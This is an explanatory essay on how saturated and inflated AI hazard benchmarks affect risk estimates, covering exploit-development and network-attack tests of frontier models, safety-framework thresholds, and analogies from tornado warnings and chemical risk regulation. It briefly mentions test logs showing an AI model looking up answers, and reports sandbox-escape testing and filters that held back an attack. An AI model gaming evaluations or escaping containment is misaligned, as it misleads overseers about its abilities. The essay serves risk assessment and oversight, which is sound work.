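Epoch AI then combined about fifteen benchmarks in one index. Most of them measure how well a model develops exploits, which are working attacks that use a known flaw. Two were new and still had plenty of room for higher scores. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, a program that runs code from web pages, and awards points for each of 16 levels of control over it. ExploitGym uses 898 flaws in several kinds of software and gives credit only if the model can run arbitrary code. On the combined index, Mythos Preview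 was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but a comparison on the older tests alone could easily have missed it.

A score below 100% can also hide further gains in skill, because faulty tasks lower the highest score a perfect model could get, often by an unknown amount. On CyberGym, Anthropic reports 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI treats 95% as the maximum because some task descriptions are too vague, and suspects that even this is too high. Ding and Wu found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of the tasks. If all of those were impossible, no model could score above 78%, so Mythos Preview must have passed some of them. The real maximum could be anywhere from 83% to 100%, so a risk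 modeler can't tell whether the next model has room to improve.

Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser show that a small gain near the top of a benchmark can hide a large gain in skill. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview differ by at most seven points on Cybench. Yet Opus 4.6 had turned Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably when Anthropic later tested the task formally. Nearly all the successes used the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models after Anthropic removed them. Overall, it could use four flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably. Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences, so these were not complete attacks on a user's computer.

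Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that the new hacking skills follow a long-standing trend rather than a sudden jump. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies. Meserole's evidence includes a forecast from early 2025 that models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, a year later. Most leading models scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview scored 93%. But scores stop at 100%, so no model could beat the forecast by more than 13 points, and the comparison could not have revealed a very large jump in skill. Meserole also warns that many public hacking benchmarks are close to saturation.

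### Did models get better at finding flaws?

An attacker has to find a flaw before writing an exploit for it. Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws than in writing exploits. It knows of no unsaturated benchmark that measures how well models find flaws in source code, so the evidence comes from what companies found in their own software.

Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations recorded about 2.4 times as many serious flaws in April 2026 as the 2025 average, and about 3.6 times as many in May. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, estimated that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks.

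However, the rise coincided with a large increase in spending. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and OpenAI started a similar programme. If companies had spent as much on older models, they might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a startup, claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. Meserole points out that researchers at Berkeley found 15 previously unknown flaws with the leading models of spring 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 by that August.

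The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools when they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that older models were already very good at finding flaws. The result is also what we would expect from a saturated benchmark. Once other tools have removed nearly every flaw that an AI model can find, even a much better model will find little, so the result can't show whether Mythos Preview is better.

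Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still help attackers, who would waste less time on flaws they can't use. Someone would have to give an older and a newer model the same unexamined code and the same budget to test whether the newer one is better at finding flaws. Until then, a risk modeler has good reason to raise the estimate for developing exploits, but much less reason to raise the estimate for finding flaws by as much.

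### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. This scale has no fixed maximum, although the tasks on it do. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI estimated in November 2025 that task length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI can't yet say whether progress has become permanently faster.

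Even this measurement is near its ceiling. AISI's set has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and solved the sixth after AISI lifted its limit on how much text a model could process. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a task length. The limit keeps the results comparable, but it also makes the published figures understate what the models can do.

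AISI also has two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack machine by machine. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in Mythos Preview's favour nearly one time in five. Mythos Preview completed the second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. These counts are too small to measure the difference between the two models well, but unlike a puzzle score, they show that both can carry out a long attack.

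In the Cybench pilot, the experts in Group B gave low estimates because real operations involve many connected problems and because few criminals would know how to use a model well. Much of the first reason and part of the second no longer apply to a model that completes 32 connected steps by itself. Group B's 38% reflects doubt about models that solve puzzles, so it doesn't suit a model that has done more than that.

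Some of the doubt remains justified. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network or responds to alarms. Anthropic draws a similarly limited conclusion from outside tests of an early version of Mythos Preview: it can attack at least small company networks with weak security. The same version found no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. AISI is building harder ranges and adding active defences to them.

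## What does a capability threshold still tell us once most new models cross it?

AI developers use hazard scores in their safety frameworks to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold and needs stronger safeguards. A low score can rule out the danger, but a high score doesn't confirm it, because a model that answers questions about viruses well may still be of little use to an attacker.

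Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* applies this logic to the company's own models. Anthropic must use stricter safeguards if a model has reached a threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

How much we learn when a model crosses a line depends on how many harmless models cross it too. Let p be the share of new models that are really dangerous, and q the share of harmless models that cross anyway. If every dangerous model crosses, then

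chance that a model over the line is dangerous = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose one new model in ten is dangerous:

| Harmless models that cross | All models that cross | Chance that a model over the line is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 53% |
| 50% | 55% | 18% |
| 90% | 91% | 11% |

In the last row, crossing the line raises the estimate only from 10% to 11%. The calculation assumes that every dangerous model crosses the line, so a model below it is harmless in every row, but in the last row only 9% of models fall below it. Score inflation moves a benchmark towards the last row by pushing harmless models over the line. Saturation has the same effect even if scores aren't inflated, because nearly every new model passes.

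Anthropic ran into this problem in early 2025, when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on questions from LAB-Bench. It called the test saturated and said it could no longer use the result to rule the risk out. A developer in this position has to weigh other evidence, and there is no agreed way to do so. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends combining several kinds of test, because one result is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold, but it adds that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. Many of the thresholds refer to "significant" or "material" help for attackers, and each company decides what those words mean.

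### Two verdicts in biology

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two lines for each type of risk. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine release. A model between the lines is in the yellow zone and needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is above the red line, its developer should stop. The lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and found none above a red line. In biology and chemistry, however, it could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone, and it said it would need a detailed study of the threats to claim more.

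On the biology tests, the lab rated the models green for finding mistakes in laboratory procedures and yellow for hazardous knowledge. The knowledge rating also depended on whether models refused to answer, so it doesn't measure knowledge alone.

The 18 models ranged from some of the leading systems of the time to one with only 7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. A threshold that most of these varied models may have crossed doesn't help anyone choose which ones to examine first. The yellow rating also had no direct consequences, because other companies had already built and released the models.

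Amazon reached a firmer conclusion about its own model, Nova Premier, which scored 84% on WMDP-Bio. It concluded that the model was safe to release (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). Answering questions correctly falls far short of Amazon's threshold, which a model crosses by giving expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a weapon, with material help beyond what public sources offer.

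| Test | Nova Pro (earlier model) | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP-Chem | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA (correcting a laboratory procedure) | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-bench (finding mistakes, open answers) | 10% | 23% |

The 84% score on WMDP-Bio does little to rule out danger, especially since models can guess many of the answers from the options alone. Krishna and colleagues note that Nova Premier's WMDP scores are typical of leading models, but that is reassuring only if the typical leading model is safe. The 23% score is better evidence of safety, because a model that misses most mistakes in a procedure would be a poor guide for a beginner. But scores on the two procedural tests also rose by 13 and 14 points in one generation, so later models may not score so low.

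Amazon also used an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights, which selected 120 questions and left out any that appeared word for word in WMDP. Nova Premier answered 78 of them directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The experts rated the direct answers 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold, and described its analysis as limited and exploratory.

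The conclusion about biology therefore depends on how much more an attacker would need, which the tests did not measure. Experts graded the model's answers, but no beginners tried to use them. Amazon may well have been right, since in the later Active Site trial, access to the leading models of mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many beginners completed the core laboratory tasks. But Krishna and colleagues do not specify what score on any of the four tests would have changed the conclusion.

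For hacking, Amazon relied on a low score. Nova Premier knew more about security than Nova Pro but didn't solve a larger share of 40 hacking puzzles. However, on at least one puzzle, Nova Premier had outlined a working approach when Amazon's content filters stopped it from writing the attack. A low score obtained with the filters on may reflect the filters as well as the model's skill, so it can't rule out danger from someone who gets around them.

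### Claude Opus 4 and the unproven danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, though it had not established that the model needed them. The threshold for these safeguards is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could therefore no longer rule out that Opus 4 had this ability.

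The test results were only part of the reason Anthropic gave Opus 4 extra protections. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to use them on its next leading model, even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to practise using the safeguards before they became essential. They included AI filters that block a narrow range of dangerous biological information, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

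The threshold could still separate some models. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation as Opus 4, improved less on the weapons-related tests, and Anthropic judged that it did not come close to the level of concern. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protection, AI Safety Level 4. So a developer that can no longer rule out that a model has crossed one threshold may still be able to rule out a higher one, as long as its tests can measure the higher level of skill.

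### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has another threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026 it said it had met this one because of what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings two years' worth of improvement at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and even greater acceleration must seem likely to follow.

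Under the second test, Anthropic can either observe the doubling or expect it. In a financial filing on 10 November, it based its decision on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 one day earlier, it had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

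A good reason to allow expectations is that benchmark scores show an acceleration in progress only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic has acknowledged that it once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.

Observed progress did not settle the matter either. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR later read the unredacted report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the error in either estimate, so whether Anthropic had crossed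 the threshold in July depends more on judgement than on measurement.

Four days before the filing, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the confidential evidence, and few outsiders have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. According to Zinner, the removed material included forecasts for future models, and the filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Public tests may not make up for the missing evidence, because the skills involved in AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment,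 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

### Do such decisions weaken a threshold?

Critics worry that a company that sets its own threshold can also move it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Khlaaf and Myers West, compares AI companies with the early nuclear industry. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, a level similar to the risks people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should calculate the risk and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West, who are mainly concerned with military AI, argue that AI companies now do both and use the idea of an arms race to justify lower standards.

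AI companies' thresholds also tend to be vaguer than Starr's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The best framework scored 34% and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

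*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define Safety Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. Its May 2025 policy did not publicly define Level 4, although the company was about to release Opus 4 under Level 3 and had ruled out the need for Level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Companies need to be able to revise early rules, but outsiders can't check a claim that a model is below a level unless that level is publicly defined.

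The defence of such a threshold is that it is meant to trigger safeguards before anyone has proof of danger. If a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L from a dangerous model, it is worth using whenever the chance of danger is greater than C/L. When the loss is 100 times the cost, any chance above 1% is enough. A developer who puts the chance at 11% should then use the safeguard, even though the test raised that estimate only from 10%.

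This is a better argument for the safeguards than for the test, because the same safeguards would have been worthwhile at 10%, before anybody ran the benchmark. Once most new models cross a threshold, it makes sense to apply safeguards to all of them by default and use tests only to exempt models that are clearly weak.

The defence is convincing for Opus 4, because Anthropic changed how it protected the model. It is harder to assess for the research threshold, because Anthropic said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic's policy includes plans for this situation, such as recording critical development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. If companies keep announcing that they have met thresholds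 and little changes, the announcements will become less useful as warnings, whatever the evidence from other fields shows about false alarms.

A company's decision to put stricter safeguards on a new model doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so it doesn't justify a risk modeler raising the estimated chance of harm as if a laboratory trial had confirmed a dangerous capability. A decision not to add safeguards is equally weak evidence of safety if the company never specified what result would have led it to add them.

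### How late could a warning come?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testing can fall behind AI progress. They place all dangerous capabilities on one scale of severity, and a model's estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected. If the true level is y and tests detect danger at a rate r(u) around each level u, then

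P(estimate is no higher than x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y

If the rate is a constant k, the estimate is on average about 1/k below the truth. The shortfall is larger when there are few tests for the more severe dangers.

One of the paper's illustrations uses a capability scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. It compares a strong set of tests with a weak one that detects danger at a quarter of the rate. The reported results fit rates of 2 and 0.5 per level. With the weak set, the chance of still having missed the crossing when AI reaches level 10 is exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If evaluators have few tests above level 6, so that the rate there falls to 0.1 for both sets, that chance rises to exp(−0.5 − 0.4), or 41%, with the weak set and to 9% with the strong set. If the threshold is also well above level 6, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of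 the time with either set.

Bova and colleagues assume that a test never detects a danger that isn't there, so their model doesn't directly include inflated scores. But it can show how inflation, which only raises results, can still delay a warning if evaluators stop trusting the scores. Bova and colleagues list the temptation to dismiss early warnings as false positives, especially close to a deadline, as an obstacle to good testing. Suppose evaluators know their tests are inflated and wrongly dismiss half of the genuine warnings at random. This halves the detection rate everywhere and raises the strong set's chance of missing the crossing from 9% to exp(−1.2), or 30%.

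A saturated benchmark has a detection rate of zero for any level of danger above its hardest task. If the threshold is above that level and no other test reaches it, evaluators will never detect a model crossing it.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say the detection rates of real tests would be hard to estimate. They mainly advise dividing a limited budget between tests just beyond the level of current models and tests for much more severe dangers. The shortfall keeps growing if evaluators prepare only for the next small step, but they can't see how quickly models are approaching the threshold if they test only for that. Starting late makes both problems worse, because evaluators then have to build more tests in less time and know less about the trend.

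### Replacing outgrown hacking tests

Governments and companies started replacing the old hacking tests in 2026. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models. In late June, the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that measures whether a model can run its own code on another machine, gain higher privileges and reach a restricted network. The Frontier Model Forum's February report still lists Cybench among the tests that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta cite.

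Scores on classified tests should be less inflated, but if the results are secret too, independent modelers can't use them in a public risk estimate or check a developer's claim that its model is below a threshold. Secrecy also doesn't prevent saturation. According to Axios, Stanford's 2026 AI Index warns that tests their designers expected to stay difficult for years are saturated within months. A new test can give clear negative results again, but perhaps only for a few generations of models.

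David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the company's AI agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, with the help of extra training and human expertise. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so it benefits from the view that public tests are useless, but its experience fits the rapid rise in Cybench scores. Slater wants new tests to use longer attacks in realistic networks and to record how much effort or money each attack takes. Those records would help distinguish between models that complete every attack, because one could still need ten times as much effort or money as another.

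## What have other fields learned from warnings and risk estimates that run too high?

Alarm fatigue, a term best known from hospitals, is the tendency to respond slowly to an alarm, or ignore it, after hearing many false ones. If it affects the people who make decisions about AI models, inflated hazard scores could make them less cautious even while raising the estimated risk. Weather forecasters worry about the same problem with tornado warnings. Regulators of toxic chemicals and nuclear power have long argued over whether to make risk estimates high on purpose.

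Even a good test produces mostly false alarms when real danger is rare. Suppose 1 AI model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 95% of dangerous models and 30% of safe ones. Out of 400 models, it flags 19 of the 20 dangerous ones and 114 of the 380 safe ones. Only 19 of its 133 alarms, or one in seven, are right. The test is still informative, because only one of the 267 models it passes is dangerous.

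People use "false alarm rate" for both the share of safe models that a test flags, which is 30% in this example, and the share of its alarms that are false, which is 86%. The tornado studies use the second measure, which is closer to what people who receive warnings experience.

If evaluators lose patience and act on a random half of the alarms, they will stop only nine or ten of the 20 dangerous models. A less sensitive test that flagged 70% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones would raise 33 alarms, and evaluators who acted on every one would stop 14 dangerous models. The more sensitive test would then protect people less, but only if false alarms make evaluators respond this way.

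### Tornado warnings

About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms. It estimates that, other things being equal, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the share was one standard deviation higher.

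The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning about what they had done. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms helped predict whether people took protective action, but it did not predict how common they thought false alarms were. This is puzzling, because false alarms should wear down trust only if people notice them. The National Weather Service doesn't tell the public afterwards that a warning was false, and people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Some other difference between counties may explain part of the link between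 false alarms and protective action.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual share of false alarms in the southeastern United States did not predict whether people took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely also notice more of the false ones. According to Trainor and colleagues, much of the earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes also found that false alarms had no effect.

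Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real hazards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had started requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning. The share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes with a warning fell from 75% to 58%. If each correct warning covers one tornado, then for every 100 tornadoes, forecasters issued about 68 fewer false alarms and missed 17 more tornadoes.

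Missed tornadoes can damage trust as well. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues studied how both kinds of error affect trust in the National Weather Service, and how that trust affects people's intended response to future warnings, in *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015). An AI evaluator who raises a threshold to avoid false alarms also risks missing more real dangers, and one missed danger could damage trust more than many false alarms.

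### An experiment with icy roads

Real counties differ in many ways, but an experimenter can change the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 354 psychology students in the analysis.

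Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted cost $5,000 if the temperature fell to freezing, so it paid to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice on each of 60 nights, 18 of which turned out to be freezing. LeClerc set the aid to advise salting at different chances of freezing for different groups of students. Some students also saw the chance of freezing.

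| Aid advised salting from | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezes missed | Cost per night, advice only | Cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

The costs are averages of each choice's expected cost, given the chance of freezing, so luck with the weather does not affect them. Students who got only a temperature forecast averaged $1,084. Among students who saw only the advice, the group with the most false alarms did no better.

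Trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 on a six-point scale as false alarms became rarer, but decisions did not always improve. Changing the aid's rule from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to decisions, trust or how closely students followed the advice. Showing the probability worked better. Among students whose aid used the 20% rule, it cut the average cost by $59 a night and made them follow the advice more closely.

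This experiment provides limited evidence about alarm fatigue. At least half of the aid's alarms were false in every group, so it didn't test how people treat a system that is usually right. The students also had little to lose. But other laboratory studies had similar results. LeClerc reviews studies in which people responded more slowly to less reliable alarms, including one on medical diagnosis and one on students learning to monitor ships. Drivers also followed a warning system more often when it gave fewer false alarms.

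Alarm fatigue therefore seems real, but its strength varies a lot. The clearest evidence comes from tasks in which people get many alarms in a short time, soon learn which were false, and give something up each time they respond. Outside the laboratory, most people who evacuated unnecessarily before a hurricane evacuate again the next time, according to research that LeClerc cites.

The experiment also shows that a high share of false alarms doesn't prove that the risk estimates are too high. The aid that used the 20% rule gave the best possible advice, yet 64% of its alarms were false, because salting a road costs far less than leaving it icy. If a safeguard is worth using at a 1% chance of disaster, 99 out of 100 alarms raised at that probability will be false even if the estimate is exactly right. To find out whether the estimates are inflated, a modeler has to compare the stated probabilities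 with how often the event happens.

### Cautious estimates of cancer risk

In the 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deliberately estimated cancer risks on the high side. It often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, used results from the most sensitive animals and counted benign tumours along with malignant ones. Some estimates were for a person who spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot.

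Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), argued that this practice could make people less safe. The padding multiplies, like errors in the steps of a cyberattack, so an estimate built from five factors comes out 32 times too high if each factor is twice its expected value. Regulators could still compare risks if every estimate were 32 times too high, but the padding differs between risks. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and the agency overestimates A by a factor of two and B by a factor of ten. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the agency restricts B and companies replace it with A, more people will get cancer.

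Padding is usually greatest for the risks that scientists understand least. Regulators have good counts of road deaths, so a twofold difference between estimates of the benefit of air bags seems large. Estimates for a carcinogen often differ by a factor of 100, which leaves much more room to choose a high one. Cautious estimates therefore direct money and attention towards poorly understood risks, even when a well-understood risk does more harm.

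This nearly distorted a decision about petrol in 1985, when the EPA wanted to reduce the lead in it. Critics objected that the change could increase benzene, a carcinogen. The benzene estimate came from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, and the EPA assumed that the risk fell only in proportion to the dose. The estimate of heart disease from lead covered only white men aged 40 to 59, because the best data came from them. The comparison therefore exaggerated the risk from benzene relative to lead, but lead still looked so much worse that the EPA went ahead with the reduction.

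Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the expected value, which weights each possible risk by its probability. If there is a 90% chance that a chemical causes 1 cancer per 100,000 people and a 10% chance that it causes 10, the expected value is 1.9, while the most likely estimate is 1 and the cautious estimate is 10. They also warn that officials who know estimates are inflated will start to discount them and rely more on cost and politics. This would be alarm fatigue among experts, although they offer no data on how often it happens.

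### Finkel's reply

At the end of the 1980s, Finkel argued in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?* that risk estimates are often less cautious than critics claim. They leave out some dangers, such as chemicals people inhale from hot tap water in the shower. They also treat people as equally sensitive to carcinogens, though some are probably much more sensitive than others. Scientists could compare predictions from animal studies with human cancer rates for only about two dozen substances, but one research group found that the cautious methods agreed fairly well with those rates on average.

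Finkel also disputes the argument about multiplication. Many uncertain quantities have a few very high possible values that pull up the average. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 units, but only about one home in five exceeded that. The right figure for calculating total harm can therefore be higher than the level in most homes.

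The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, which Finkel wrote in 1994, describes a risk whose middle estimate is X, with a standard error of a factor of ten in either direction. The average is 14X and the 90th percentile is 19X. A regulator who uses the 90th percentile seems very cautious, but that estimate is only about a third above the average.

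The two sides can both be right about the arithmetic. Nichols and Zeckhauser assume that the value used for each factor is twice that factor's average, while Finkel points out that a value near the top of the range may be close to the average. Which of these is true for a given quantity depends on how uncertain it is and how far its highest values extend.

The cyber risk models have this kind of skew. For ransomware against smaller companies, one estimate from Murray and colleagues' simulated panel ran from about $30 million to $2.9 billion in damage a year. If that range follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed quantities, the median is about $295 million and the mean is about $774 million. A modeler who reported the median to remove excess caution would report less than half of the expected damage.

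None of this justifies leaving an inflated benchmark score uncorrected. In a National Academies essay, Finkel recommends starting from the most cautious assumption that knowledgeable scientists find plausible, and distinguishes caution from simple measurement error. When test logs show that an AI model looked up the answers, its full score isn't a plausible measure of its skill. Leaked solutions and badly written questions also inflate scores by amounts that nobody chose, unlike the EPA's deliberately cautious assumptions.

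### Where does caution belong?

Other members of Finkel's committee replied in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious assumptions where data are lacking, but objected to keeping one just because the better-supported alternative gives a lower risk. For formaldehyde, new data on how much of the chemical reaches the tissue reduced the upper estimate of cancer risk at one concentration from 1.6% to 0.033%. The members feared that a rule favouring high estimates would discourage this kind of research.

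They also argued that people who choose the cautious assumptions end up making the policy. Both sides used the example of a trip to the airport. Finkel pointed out that a sensible traveller plans for a long journey, because missing a flight is worse than waiting. They replied that the traveller would rather know that the drive normally takes 30 minutes and has less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour, and then decide how early to leave. Someone with a cheap ticket and another flight an hour later might accept a chance of delay that a surgeon on the way to an operation would not.

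The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission mostly separates the estimate from the decision. Its policy, *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), requires probabilistic assessments that support the agency's decisions to be "as realistic as practicable", with supporting data open to public review. The agency puts the caution in the plant's design, where several barriers and backup systems protect the public if one fails. Under the policy, realistic estimates can justify either removing a rule or adding one. *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) describes how the policy still guides the agency's research.

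Even this agency builds some caution into its estimates. When a commenter asked it to stop assuming that cancer risk is proportional to radiation dose, with no safe level, it kept the assumption because there was no convincing evidence of a safe dose. When scientists can't tell which of two theories is right, the assessor has to calculate with one of them or show both results.

For a single decision, it may not matter whether caution is added to the estimated probability of harm or to the weight given to the loss. Suppose the best estimate of the probability is 1%, and a safeguard costs 2% of the loss it would prevent. The safeguard is then not worth its cost. It becomes worthwhile if a cautious modeler triples the probability to 3%, or if the decision-maker instead counts the loss as three times as bad.

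Padding a risk estimate from 1% to 3% can mislead other people who use it. A second modeler who doesn't know about the padding may triple the estimate again, to 9%, while someone who suspects padding may divide it by an arbitrary amount. If 3% becomes the baseline for a later AI model, the comparison will understate the risk that model adds. If the modeler instead reports 1% and the decision-maker explains the extra weight given to the loss, everyone can see the caution and debate how much is right.

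One objection is that no estimate is free of value judgements. Finkel points out that a "best estimate" also reflects a choice about how bad it is to be too high or too low. In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) defends value-neutral assessment against the related view that assessors have a moral duty to consider the consequences of error when they choose a model or a value. MacGillivray argues that this view treats risk assessment too much like a statistical test, in which a scientist must accept or reject a hypothesis.

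Assessors avoid much of the problem by reporting a range of probabilities instead of a single value. But the range must still include the worst plausible cases. Otherwise decision-makers can't know what to guard against, and multiplying a middle estimate by a standard safety factor will give too much protection in some cases and too little in others.

### How well do these findings apply to AI?

The argument for separating the estimate from the decision applies directly to AI, because it depends on arithmetic and on how people reuse numbers. The evidence on alarm fatigue is harder to apply, because LeClerc's students made 60 decisions in one sitting and got quick feedback, whereas an AI developer decides on safeguards for a leading model only a few times a year. An evaluator therefore has fewer chances to tire of alarms or to learn how reliable they are.

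Feedback about AI can also be misleading. If a developer adds safeguards to a flagged model and no attack follows, the alarm may have been false or the safeguards may have worked. Sceptics cited the release of GPT-5.5 without catastrophe against Anthropic's warnings. That release is some evidence about the danger, but we can learn little about the risk of a rare event from a few months without one.

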